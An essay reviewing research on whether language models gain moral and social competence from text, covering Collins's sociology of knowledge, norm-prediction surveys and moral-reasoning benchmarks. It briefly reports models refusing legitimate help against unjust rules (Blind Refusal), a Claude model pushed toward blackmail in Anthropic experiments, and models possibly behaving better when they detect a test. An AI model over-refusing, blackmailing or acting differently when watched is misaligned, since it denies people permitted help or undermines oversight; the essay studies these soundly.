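### Feeling, or what feeling does

Someone who thinks that moral skill requires feeling can cite E.V.R., who knew what to do and still managed his life badly. Dreyfus and Dreyfus similarly thought that expertise develops through involvement and regret. On this view, a model trained on text has descriptions of regret but not the experience of it, so it may resemble E.V.R. in answering questions about behaviour well and then failing when it has to act.

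The opposing view is that a model needs only something that serves the same function as feelings. In Damasio's theory, feelings quickly warn people off bad options, which they need because they can't think through every option in time. A system that computes faster might manage with explicit reasoning, or with internal states like those that Anthropic found. The patients who recognised emotions better when told to look at the eyes are a small example of replacing one means with another.

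In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, who also worked on NoRA, connects this to *sentimentalism*, the family of theories on which moral judgement depends on emotion. Lazar asks whether a machine that was morally competent but felt nothing would be a counterexample. But if its judgements depended on circuits that work like emotions, that might support sentimentalism. Anthropic's experiments don't settle the matter, because they show that emotion-like states can make a model more or less likely to blackmail someone, but not that the model needs those states to judge that blackmail is wrong.

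The functional view seems better supported where feeling is a means to noticing, choosing or learning, since there is no evidence that these require a living body. It is less convincing where feeling is part of what one person owes another. A widow may value a letter partly because the writer was sad too, and would think less of it if she learned he had felt nothing. But this concerns what the letter means to her rather than the writer's skill, since someone who is truly sorry can still write a clumsy letter.

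E.V.R.'s case also suggests a way to test whether a model is missing this ability. Researchers could ask the model what somebody should do in a written case, then put it in the same situation in the middle of a long task, without any sign that the situation is a moral one. If its conduct was consistently worse than its advice, it would have E.V.R.'s problem, whatever the cause. If the two matched, it would be harder to say how lacking a body had impaired it, at least in work that consists of reading and writing. A doctor would still need to practise aloud to keep her voice steady.

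## The shared norms of a living community

A steady voice will not help the doctor much if the family expects her to speak to the eldest son and she speaks to the wife instead. Knowing what a family expects takes collective knowledge, which Collins thinks people acquire only by living in the group that has it. If he is right, readers and language models should not be able to get much of it from text.

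### Greetings and salutes

Collins and Thorne illustrate this kind of knowledge by comparing a salute with a greeting. A soldier can salute again by repeating the same arm movement. But a man who says "Good morning, how are you?" to the same colleague each time they pass in the corridor will soon seem to be joking or unwell. To keep greeting her properly, he has to change what he does, perhaps to a nod and then to a half-smile. The same nod might look rude in another country.

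A machine can copy a salute from a description of the movement, but no such description is enough to teach it to greet or comfort people. Programs that followed hand-coded rules were bad at such things, partly because they could not tell when it was acceptable to break a rule. Collins accepts that language models come much closer, because they learn from what people in a society have written, but he objects that they start in the wrong place.

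### Learning to tell the truth

Socialisation is the process by which someone becomes a competent member of a group through taking part in its life. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, divides it into three stages:

- *Primary*: at home, a small child learns to speak and acquires moral concepts.
- *Secondary*: at school, the child learns to read and write and meets some technical ideas.
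- *Tertiary*: at university or in an apprenticeship, an adult learns the language and skills of a specialism.

A language model begins with written text, most of the way through the secondary stage, and never goes through the primary one. Collins thinks this is why models have "no moral compass". When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books he had supposedly written. One did not seem to exist, two were altered titles of other people's books, and a fourth had mistakes in its title and date. ChatGPT presented these errors as fluently as it presented facts.

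Collins calls his own account of what the family contributes speculative. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time. If the parent called it a dog one day and a dummy the next, the child would never learn the word, and might never learn that there is a stable world to describe correctly or incorrectly. So a child learning to speak is already learning to tell the truth, which Collins regards as the first building block of a moral sense. A family can teach this because it limits what the child hears. A model trained on the internet has no such limit, because its training data contains opinions of every kind, and people with eccentric views often write the most.

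Collins thinks the lack of an upbringing would be enough to explain why models make things up, though some would say the reason is simply that they are not conscious. In Collins's thought experiment, a newborn can miraculously read. The baby is fully conscious, but it has the internet instead of a family, and nobody tells it what to read. Collins thinks it would also form no stable picture of the world.

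Nobody can check what such a baby would do, so the thought experiment clarifies his theory but doesn't support it. I think he also underestimates how much writers agree. He says models write fluent English because nearly everyone who writes English is fluent. Nearly everyone who writes about rattles also calls them rattles, and most people who write about taking food to a bereaved family treat it as a kindness, so a model should be able to learn these things in the same way. Collins's worry is more convincing on questions that divide people, where the most common view online may not be the most common in the society.

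Collins allows that the gap could close. If machines could understand speech, and recognise objects at least as well as a physically disabled child can, somebody might bring one up in a family. Researchers tried this with the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky, who made little progress with language. In 2024 Collins thought the necessary abilities were no longer beyond the reach of future technology. Meanwhile, developers rely on human raters to correct models after pretraining, a process he calls retrospective socialisation.

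A referee told Collins that his paper was out of date before publication because a newer version of ChatGPT had not invented any books. Collins replied that a developer could fix the invented titles by checking them against a catalogue, without changing the underlying tendency. If developers had removed that tendency, he wanted to know how, because that would teach us something about human socialisation too.

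### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins and Thorne's best example of collective knowledge comes from physics. Collins sent a paper to a small group of scientists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in spacetime that Einstein's theory predicts. The paper, by a physics professor, argued that their whole approach, sending laser light through tubes with the air pumped out, could not work. One recipient said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but all the recipients decided not to pursue it.

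When Collins asked why, they gave seven reasons between them. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and had not come across this article or anything like it by him. The author had little record of scientific achievement. The journal's contributors mostly cited one another. The style was somehow wrong, and the paper seemed a typical cranky attack on relativity, of an outdated kind. Collins added an eighth reason from his own knowledge of the field: physicists are trained to pay attention to some journals and not others.

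Collins and Thorne call these judgements almost entirely tacit and say that physicists acquire them mainly by talking to one another in small groups that models can't join. But the physicists put seven of their reasons into words, and a program could look up the author's record or count the citations. It is harder to know how much each reason should count. Collins and Thorne observe that a rule against papers that cite the same few people too often might exclude their own, which cites Collins a great deal. A rule against unusual ideas would exclude every important discovery. One physicist mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein", and physicists did investigate Joe Weber's very surprising claim about detectors because he had earned their respect.

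Schools and hospitals depend on similar judgements. Suppose a head teacher receives a well-written complaint from a parent about a member of staff. Her colleagues know that he complains every term and that he was right about the last teacher. They could write down both facts, but it would be much harder to write down how seriously to take him this time, and someone who had only the letter would probably misjudge that.

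An outsider may not notice that something is missing. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes models that researchers set up with documents from fringe physics. One answer to the question of whether the LIGO observatory had detected gravitational waves was that its signals were real but best understood as "vacuum waves", not as curvature of spacetime. The researchers who weren't physicists could not have told these answers from orthodox ones without help from the physicists among them.

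### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tried to make models fail on a puzzle that nobody had written about. In the original puzzle, the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant chooses one of three boxes. One contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to show a goat and lets her switch. She should switch, because her first box has a 1/3 chance of containing the car and the remaining box has a 2/3 chance.

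In the new version, survivors of an apocalypse play the game. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne put it to 20 language models, and all of them recommended switching. Some of the models' answers mentioned the apocalypse but treated it as irrelevant. Collins and Thorne also got ten usable answers from people, all of whom considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should keep her first box, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one.

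The comparison was not quite fair. The people had just heard the original puzzle and its answer explained, so they had reason to suspect a catch in the new one. Collins and Thorne also discarded four replies, including a bare "yes" that may have been the standard answer. Even so, it is striking that all 20 models made the mistake. They seem to have matched the question to a famous puzzle and given its standard answer. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when someone asked about a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is already *dead* when it is put in the box, and it gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive.

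Collins and Thorne call this *overshadowing*. It could do harm in a condolence letter. If a widow has mentioned that she and her husband were about to divorce, a model that has processed thousands of letters to widows might still console her for the loss of a happy marriage.

Collins and Thorne conclude more broadly that models seem to grow cleverer mainly because people write more down. When someone first asked ChatGPT about a Monty Hall game with glass doors, in 2023, it advised switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. It later got this right, and Collins and Thorne suggest that it had picked up the answer from online discussions or that its developers had put it in. The pair expected the same to happen with the apocalypse within a year or two. But Collins had also tried a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly,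 though he and Thorne admit they do not know how.

Stronger evidence against them comes from 2026, when AI solved problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had left open for decades, so nobody had written the solutions down. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses one of these results, a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. The three researchers who published it wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Models can therefore improve in ways that a growing written record does not explain.

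Collins and Thorne allow that machines might contribute to sciences in which everyone agrees on the procedures, and mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. But while a powerful enough reasoner might work out a proof that nobody has written, it could not use reasoning alone to discover a custom, such as whether the mourners in a particular town wear black or white. It would need to learn that from someone, or from something they had written.

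### Passing as a physicist

The best argument against Collins comes from his own research. From the 1970s he spent decades among physicists looking for gravitational waves, and by the late 1990s he was having technical arguments with them, although he was not a physicist. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes how he realised he could more or less pass as one. He called this ability *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in a practice gained by talking with practitioners, without doing it oneself.

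Collins and his colleagues tested for it with the Imitation Game, a forerunner of the Turing test. A judge from a particular group asks open questions of another member and of someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart. Collins says he passed as a gravitational wave physicist twice. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that people could not tell the colour-blind from the normally sighted by talking to them about colour. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about red and green.

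In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) take the idea to its extreme, conjecturing that somebody who has only talked with practitioners could become so fluent that no test using language alone would distinguish them from a practitioner. They did not really believe this, and in 2007 they set up games with blind people to find out where it failed. To their surprise, it did not fail in those games. They still treat it as a conjecture, because it is hard to be sure that someone who passes has learned from language alone.

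Ordinary teamwork depends on the same ability. Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, points out that each specialist on a large physics project can do only one or two of the jobs involved and understands the rest through talk. The project's manager may do none of the jobs, but still has to understand them through talk well enough to make sound technical decisions. In this sense, Collins says, "language contains practice". Similarly, a nurse who has never told a family that a patient will die might learn from years of conversation with colleagues to recognise when a doctor has done it badly.

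Collins gives several reasons why a model couldn't learn as much from text. He regards speaking a language as itself a practice, learned by immersion among fluent speakers. Readers also can't tell from written sources alone which of them matter. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the book in which Collins and Evans classify kinds of expertise, places knowledge gained from a field's literature below interactional expertise, because someone who has only read the literature may not know what the field considers important. The newest knowledge, like the TEA laser's short lead, also tends to spread by talk first.

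These are good reasons to expect text to contain less than talk does, but they do not show that it contains too little. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation, and a model could learn from those if it had them. Collins also says that people pick up much of their practical understanding from unexplained relationships between the words and silences in a community's language. A model can learn relationships between words during pretraining, but not silences that nobody transcribed.

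The Imitation Game also tests only what people say, so a man who neglects his children might easily convince a judge that he is a devoted father. Collins and Evans insist that conversation gives people an understanding of a practice but not the ability to carry it out.

### Reading in church

Everyday norms allow a more direct test of what text conveys. Most are unwritten and, like greetings, depend on the situation. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They had ratings from 555 Americans, who each judged how appropriate 50 of the scenarios were on a scale from 0 to 9. They asked language models to predict the average rating for each scenario.

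GPT-4.5's predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, and none of the 555 people gave ratings closer to the averages. The other three models each beat at least 98% of the people. The people could give only whole-number ratings, and when Strimling and colleagues rounded the models' predictions to match, all four models still beat at least 96% of the people.

But the people were giving their own opinions, while the models were predicting a group's. Someone who doesn't mind crying on a bus isn't wrong just because others mind it. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, a follow-up published in 2026, therefore asked 320 people to estimate the group's average ratings. The six models it tested clearly beat the average person at this too. Many people gave extreme answers even though they were estimating an average.

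So models have recovered much of one society's collective knowledge from text. Collins and Thorne could reply that the intelligence is still in the people who wrote the text. That may be true, but they would be conceding that the writing conveyed that intelligence.

Americans rated reading in church about 6.4, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people were thinking of hymns and prayers, whereas the model's answer fits someone reading a novel. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema too low, although it is the most considerate way to talk there. They also rated kissing at the cinema too high, perhaps because novels and films often show it but rarely show how it annoys the people sitting behind.

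Different models tended to make the same mistakes. In the follow-up, averaging several models' estimates hardly improved them, but averaging people's estimates improved them greatly because each person was wrong in a different way. Combinations of people and models did best. If one friend gives somebody bad advice about a funeral, another friend may well correct it, whereas a second model is more likely to repeat the first model's mistake.

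Rating an action that has already been described is also easier than applying a norm that nobody has mentioned. A good waiter told to "take the glasses" leaves the half-full ones. *Where Norms and References Collide* tested models on instructions whose meaning depends on unstated norms like this, in tasks such as tidying and serving, and even the strongest models were inconsistent.

### Ninety societies

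People have written a great deal about life in America. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests how models do elsewhere by comparing four of them with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* describes the full survey, which covered 150 scenarios rated on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

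Eriksson and colleagues first measured, within each society, how well a model's estimates correlated with people's ratings across scenarios. The table gives the average correlation in each region, from the worst model to the best.

| Region | Societies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| West (all of Europe, North America, Australia and a few others) | 38 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Latin America | 14 | 0.86–0.90 |
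| Asia | 22 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Africa | 16 | 0.76–0.79 |

These figures are fairly high everywhere, but a model can score well just by knowing what most societies have in common. The more demanding test takes one scenario at a time and compares societies. For this, Eriksson and colleagues calculated

compression = (standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies) / (standard deviation of the survey's averages across societies)

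Suppose one society rates arguing at a party at −1 and another rates it at +1. A model that puts them at −0.4 and +0.4 has a compression of 0.4. It ranks the societies correctly but makes them look far too similar. A model could also get the size of the difference right but reverse their order, so Eriksson and colleagues separately measured the correlation across societies.

The models did badly on both. Their average compression was between 0.43 and 0.49, which means they showed societies as differing less than half as much as they actually do. Their average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33. On average, three of the four models came closer to a society's ratings than about half of its own respondents did, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82% of them. But the figure for a single society ranged from 2% to 99%.

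Accuracy also depended on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences in what counts as vulgar. A travel guide will warn visitors not to kiss in public, but it probably won't cover how people feel about chatting in a library. The researchers treat this explanation as provisional because they had only 15 behaviours to compare.

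Asking in the local language helped a little, but it did not help any of the models tell Algeria from Saudi Arabia, two countries where people had answered the same survey in Arabic. When the question named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave answers closest to its estimates for Australia.

The models' errors were larger in less developed societies, but this is weak evidence that models know less about societies that have written less online. Ratings in less developed societies also followed more unusual patterns and varied less between scenarios, and most of the link with development disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues took this into account. Their respondents were mostly students, but GPT-5 did hardly any better when asked about students specifically.

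*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) also reported that models trained on English text were mostly more accurate about Western moral norms. Fine-tuning them on global surveys made them more accurate about other cultures' norms but less accurate about those of English-speaking cultures. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more recent study in which models overestimated how much people in Western nations care about moral concerns and underestimated how much people elsewhere do.

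A national average would not settle what the doctor should do. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found that people's judgements vary within a culture and don't follow a single national norm. A model with a perfect estimate of the Algerian average could therefore still be wrong about the Algerian family in the side room. The doctor would do better to ask them who should hear the news first.

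### Customs that change after training

Someone who returns home after twenty years abroad may find that her manners have become quaint. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise likewise fades or becomes distorted if a person stops talking with practitioners. A model has a similar problem with customs that arose after its pretraining ended.

Models are not good at estimating even past changes in norms. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate ratings of 120 scenarios in 26 societies, both for the present and for twenty years earlier. They then compared the estimated changes with those between a survey from 2000 to 2003 and a later one. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have been right for about 56% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right for 65%, but the other three models did so for only 46% to 52%.

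Two of those three did show a weak correlation between the changes they estimated and the real ones, but it disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues left out the scenarios about listening to music on headphones. Portable music players and smartphones spread during those years, and people wrote about them a lot. The models seem to have detected this change but not the changes that people wrote about less. Some of the measured change may also be due to differences between the two surveys, which questioned different people.

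A model that can search the web will find newer customs once somebody has described them. This should work for a change that people argue about in print, such as livestreaming funerals. It will work less well for a change that people pick up by copying their neighbours and that nobody thinks worth mentioning.

Collins is more worried that models will socialise people, so that groups lose the differences that define them. Eriksson and colleagues' results suggest how this could happen. If people in many countries ask the same few models how to behave at a wedding or a wake, they will get advice that makes their customs look more alike than they are, and some will follow it. A later survey would then find the models more accurate, even though they had learned nothing new about those societies.

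## How well current models recognise and act on moral reasons

A model that accurately predicts how Americans rate laughing at a job interview might still fail to recognise that a joke has humiliated somebody, or recognise it and carry on. Lazar separates these two failures by distinguishing analytical from practical moral competence. He also distinguishes local competence, which is reasoning well about a single case, from global competence, which is making coherent judgements across many cases.

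Lazar and his colleagues ran most of the tests described here. In several papers, they argue that earlier research underrated the models, so it is worth checking how much each result depends on the scoring.

### Twelve cases and a reversal

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's first test. Six language models and 22 members of the public responded to twelve short moral cases from earlier research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would help. The researchers then asked 590 people, who did not know which answers came from models, to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one on each of these five points.

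From such choices, a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model calculates a score β for each language model, with the human answers set at zero. The probability that a judge prefers the language model's answer to the human one is

P = e^β / (1 + e^β)

GPT-4o scored 0.33 at identifying what mattered, so judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public on this point, and none did significantly worse on any of the five points.

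In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite twelve stories from an unpublished collection to remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35, which means judges would prefer its answer only 41% of the time. Professional philosophers also answered these cases, and the judges liked their answers no better than the public's.

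The reversal is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. The new cases were noisier, and different people answered and judged them. The cases were also unpublished, so the models could not have learned them in training. In addition, the researchers used the best human answers they had received for each case, but each model's first answer. Lazar has since written that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying the morally relevant features of written cases. But the philosophers took part only in the second experiment, where no model significantly beat even the public at this.

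### A thousand cases with distractions

Twelve cases are very few, and Lazar thinks length and style often sway human judges. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues therefore designed a test that needs no judges (*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, 2026). If someone adds only irrelevant material to a case, a competent reader should still pick out the same moral features.

GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and the researchers selected 1,000 that covered five kinds of moral concern in settings ranging from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. They then made distracting versions by adding irrelevant details, a short emotional story or an unrelated chat. Eight models listed the moral features of each version. A program converted the features into embeddings, matched each one with the most similar feature from the other version, and averaged the similarities.

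The eight models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, for lists from two unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what those features were about. A much smaller model, included as a check, sometimes scored no better than on unrelated cases. Lazar says that noticing what matters in short texts "basically seems solved", but acknowledges that the test may not be sensitive enough.

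That second possibility is serious because an average can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case and, after a distraction, misses only the one that matters most. If the other nine still match at 0.86 and the missing one's nearest match is 0.60, the average is about 0.83. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could pass by giving the same vague answer to everything.

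Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had already used the same emotional stories in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They put a story about, for example, a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before a choice such as whether to help a hit-and-run victim. In cases with an obvious right answer, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B gave to that answer by about 30 percentage points on average. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. The effects were smaller on GPT-4.1, the only larger model tested.

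The two results are compatible because the studies tested different models and asked different questions. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues asked which considerations mattered, while Shaw and colleagues mostly asked what to do or how to judge what someone had done. Mentioning a foul smell could change how much weight a model gives to each consideration without changing which ones it lists.

### What a written case has already noticed

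As in most moral tests, whoever wrote these cases had already identified what mattered in them. Lazar cautions that anyone who reduces a real situation to fewer than 500 words does almost all of the work of identifying what matters for the model.

An appendix to *Discerning What Matters* explains how a written description of a moral situation directs readers to what matters. The writer keeps the relevant details and leaves out the rest. Words such as "steal" or "lie" signal what is at stake, and a question at the end shows that there is a decision to make. Readers also assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so even a neutral detail attracts attention.

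A written case about the family in the side room might say, "The patient's wife has not understood that he is dying." The doctor instead hears the wife ask whether he will need a stair lift, and has to realise what the question implies. Adding three sentences about the curtains to the written case would still leave the sentence about the wife in it. The tests with distractions therefore show that models can keep track of a moral fact stated among irrelevant details, which is easier than recognising one that nobody has put into words.

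Video is one way around this problem, though the models in NoRA often failed to connect the right facts to an action. Lazar suggests another, which is to give a model logs of real work by AI agents in which something morally significant happened and see whether it finds the event without help.

### Marking models against philosophers

*MoReBench* (2025) tests reasoning in more detail, but its cases are also short, averaging 195 words and never exceeding 393. In one, someone must decide whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked as a kindness. The benchmark has 1,000 such dilemmas, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about them. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to include) to +3 (critically important). Another model checks which criteria an answer meets.

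The best models scored around 60 to 70%. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey by Lazar's MINT Lab, reports that models averaged 77.5% on criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% on criteria about logical reasoning, such as explaining how competing considerations bear on each other.

It is unclear how good a score of 60 or 70% is. As a check on the benchmark's criteria, experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 cases, and two sets of high-quality analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55. But the published formula gives scores from −1 to 1, while the text describes a scale from 0 to 100, so the experts may have scored either below or above the models.

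Zhu and Lazar (2026) object in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the models and the experts had done different tasks. The experts listed everything a good analysis should cover, while the models wrote an analysis. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the experts' lists the models' criteria covered.

| Model | Score for its own analysis | Share of the experts' criteria in its list |
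|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a written dilemma. However, the two small Llama models listed considerations nearly as well as the others but were much worse at using them, like Ryle's chess player who can recite the maxims but plays badly. The scoring also credits every relevant item in a list and doesn't penalise padding, whereas someone giving advice has to decide what to leave out.

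The experts also missed more than twice as many considerations as the models did. But about 45% of those only the models listed were about how to reason or present the answer, such as framing the dilemma fairly or suggesting practical steps. Those only the experts listed were more often about what would happen to the people in the case, including their careers and reputations.

Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of the experts' criteria that it judged too specific by the benchmark's own instructions. This raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. The original criteria may have been unfair, as Zhu and Lazar conclude, but general criteria are also easier to meet. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0 on the new version, so the test now hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar also complain that the experts' criteria often included extra demands,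 such as that a response be "suitable and humane", but meeting that demand may be most of the skill in talking with a bereaved family.

### Whether the judgements fit together

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". This sensitivity is a reason not to put much trust in the models' moral judgements.

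Models can also exaggerate human tendencies. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that models reflect human preferences in clear cases but show uncertainty or exaggerated biases in complex ones. One paper it cites, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), reported amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions. MINT Lab's survey gives an example from dilemmas about self-driving cars. On a measure of how strongly one factor sways the choice, GPT-4 scored above 0.9 in cases where people scored about 0.6, treating a moderate human preference almost as a fixed rule.

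The survey also describes a 2024 comparison between the abstract values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed and their judgements of concrete cases. The models' values explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their judgements, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Both models are now old, and most of the variation in people's judgements was also unexplained by their values.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested newer models with a more systematic method. To take an invented example, someone who would rather save a small wood than have a week's holiday should also rather save a large forest than have the holiday. Ajayi and colleagues used 100 "ladders", each with seven statements that ran from the least to the most desirable version of some outcome. Models chose between each rung and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. If p₁ to p₇ are the proportions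 of choices that the seven rungs won against one of those statements, a coherent model should satisfy

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

When models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. When the rungs were compared with the other statements, however, only 59.5% of ladders were free of dips, averaged across 16 versions of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1% when it reasoned before answering. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Reasoning raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2% but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

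The test is strict in that even one tiny dip counts as a failure, but lenient in that a flat sequence passes. A model that always chose the holiday, whether the alternative was to save a copse or the whole Amazon, would get a perfect score. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average win rates barely rose from the lowest step to the highest. A separate statistical test found a clear upward trend in only 58% of its sequences with reasoning.

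### Unjust rules

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested models on 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule, written by another model. For example, a tenant might ask how to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families. Most of the requests involved a good reason to break the rule, such as that it was unjust, came from someone without the authority to make it, or did not allow for an emergency. The rest were controls, in which the rule was sound and the model should have refused.

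Across 18 model versions, only 24.6% of responses to the bad rules and 4.2% of responses to the sound ones gave advice the user could act on. Pattison and colleagues counted the rest as refusals. Yet 57.5% of responses to the bad rules considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, and so did more than half of the refusals. They conclude that the models' ability to reason about a rule is disconnected from their decision to help.

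The gap is probably narrower than these figures suggest. A response counted as considering the question even if it decided that the rule was binding, and people who checked the results thought GPT-5.4 was too quick to classify responses as considering it. A response also counted as a refusal if it sent the tenant to a lawyer instead of explaining the workaround, though a sensible friend might do the same. Over half the requests about bad rules called for information that could be dangerous in itself, but models refused 59.6% of the others, so caution about dangerous information doesn't explain all the refusals.

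Greater willingness to help did not mean better judgement. Grok 4 helped undermine 58% of the bad rules but also 33.5% of the sound ones, whereas the GPT-5.4 models helped undermine only about 8 to 11% of the bad ones. According to Pattison and colleagues, Claude and Gemini models did best, but none readily helped against bad rules while firmly refusing to undermine good ones.

### From saying to doing

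An agent that sends emails or edits files has more chances than a model giving advice in a chat to act against what it would say if asked. Shaw and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, one by Shen and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, that documented a "value-action gap" between the values models state and those their actions imply. Lazar says that his group has so far worked mostly on analytical competence, and he calls its usefulness for practical competence a bet that might prove wrong.

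One early result gives the bet some support. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a language model's moral knowledge to steer agents in simulated environments. MINT Lab reports that this cut the agents' immoral behaviour by 39% without making them worse at their tasks. The knowledge guided the agents only after the researchers had connected it to the agents' choices. Moral knowledge may not be enough without such a connection, since the Claude model that Anthropic's researchers pushed towards blackmail would very probably have said that blackmail is wrong if asked.

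Comparing a model's advice with its conduct, the test that E.V.R.'s case suggests, would measure this gap more directly. The task would have to look real, because a model that detects a test may behave better than usual.

### Competence or a good imitation

An agent that passed such a test might still be imitating good conduct it had learned from text, without grasping the reasons for it. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem* in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains the underlying distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons.

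The difference matters in practice. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where a co-author of the roadmap works, gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organs for transplant. No one can check every decision in advance, and Haas and colleagues argue that evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

Haas and colleagues identify two further problems in their roadmap. The first is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral. The second is that people around the world disagree about morality, so a model used globally needs a new standard to meet. They call for both adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. Broadly, adversarial evaluations try to expose an imitation, and confirmatory ones look for positive signs of competence.

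Most existing tests don't measure very well whether models recognise moral reasons or act on them. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, observes that they mainly check whether models match human judgements. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues changed details that should make no difference to a model's response, while Ajayi and colleagues changed details that should. A stronger test would make both kinds of change to the same case. For example, a letter to a widow should stay much the same if she moves house, but should change if she mentions that she and her husband had been about to divorce.

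MINT Lab's survey describes a study of more than 50 models and 640 variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill people unless someone diverts it. Models appealed more to duties and rules when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained a choice afterwards. At least some of these explanations probably didn't give the actual reasons for the choice. People also invent reasons afterwards, so this doesn't show that models lack moral competence, but it does count against using their explanations as proof of it.

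*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. On that definition, no score on these tests could show that a model is morally competent. The roadmap's question is narrower and easier to investigate.

### What pretraining supplied

Very few of these studies tested a model before its later training. *Incoherent Values?* did, and found that only 10.1% of the sequences from the pretrained version of GLM-4.5 were free of dips, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. Some of this gap is probably due to measurement, because Ajayi and colleagues calculated the pretrained model's preferences from the probabilities it gave to each answer, which would produce more small dips than counting its choices. They also found a clear upward trend in 87.4%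 of the pretrained model's sequences, compared with 79.1% for the finished model. Pretraining therefore seems to have taught the model roughly which outcomes people consider better, and later training made its choices more regular.

Zhu and Lazar similarly suggest that models get much of their moral knowledge from pretraining, and that later training affects how they select and organise it in an answer. This would explain why small models list considerations well but are much worse at using them. The explanation remains an inference, since the experiment was not designed to separate the two stages.

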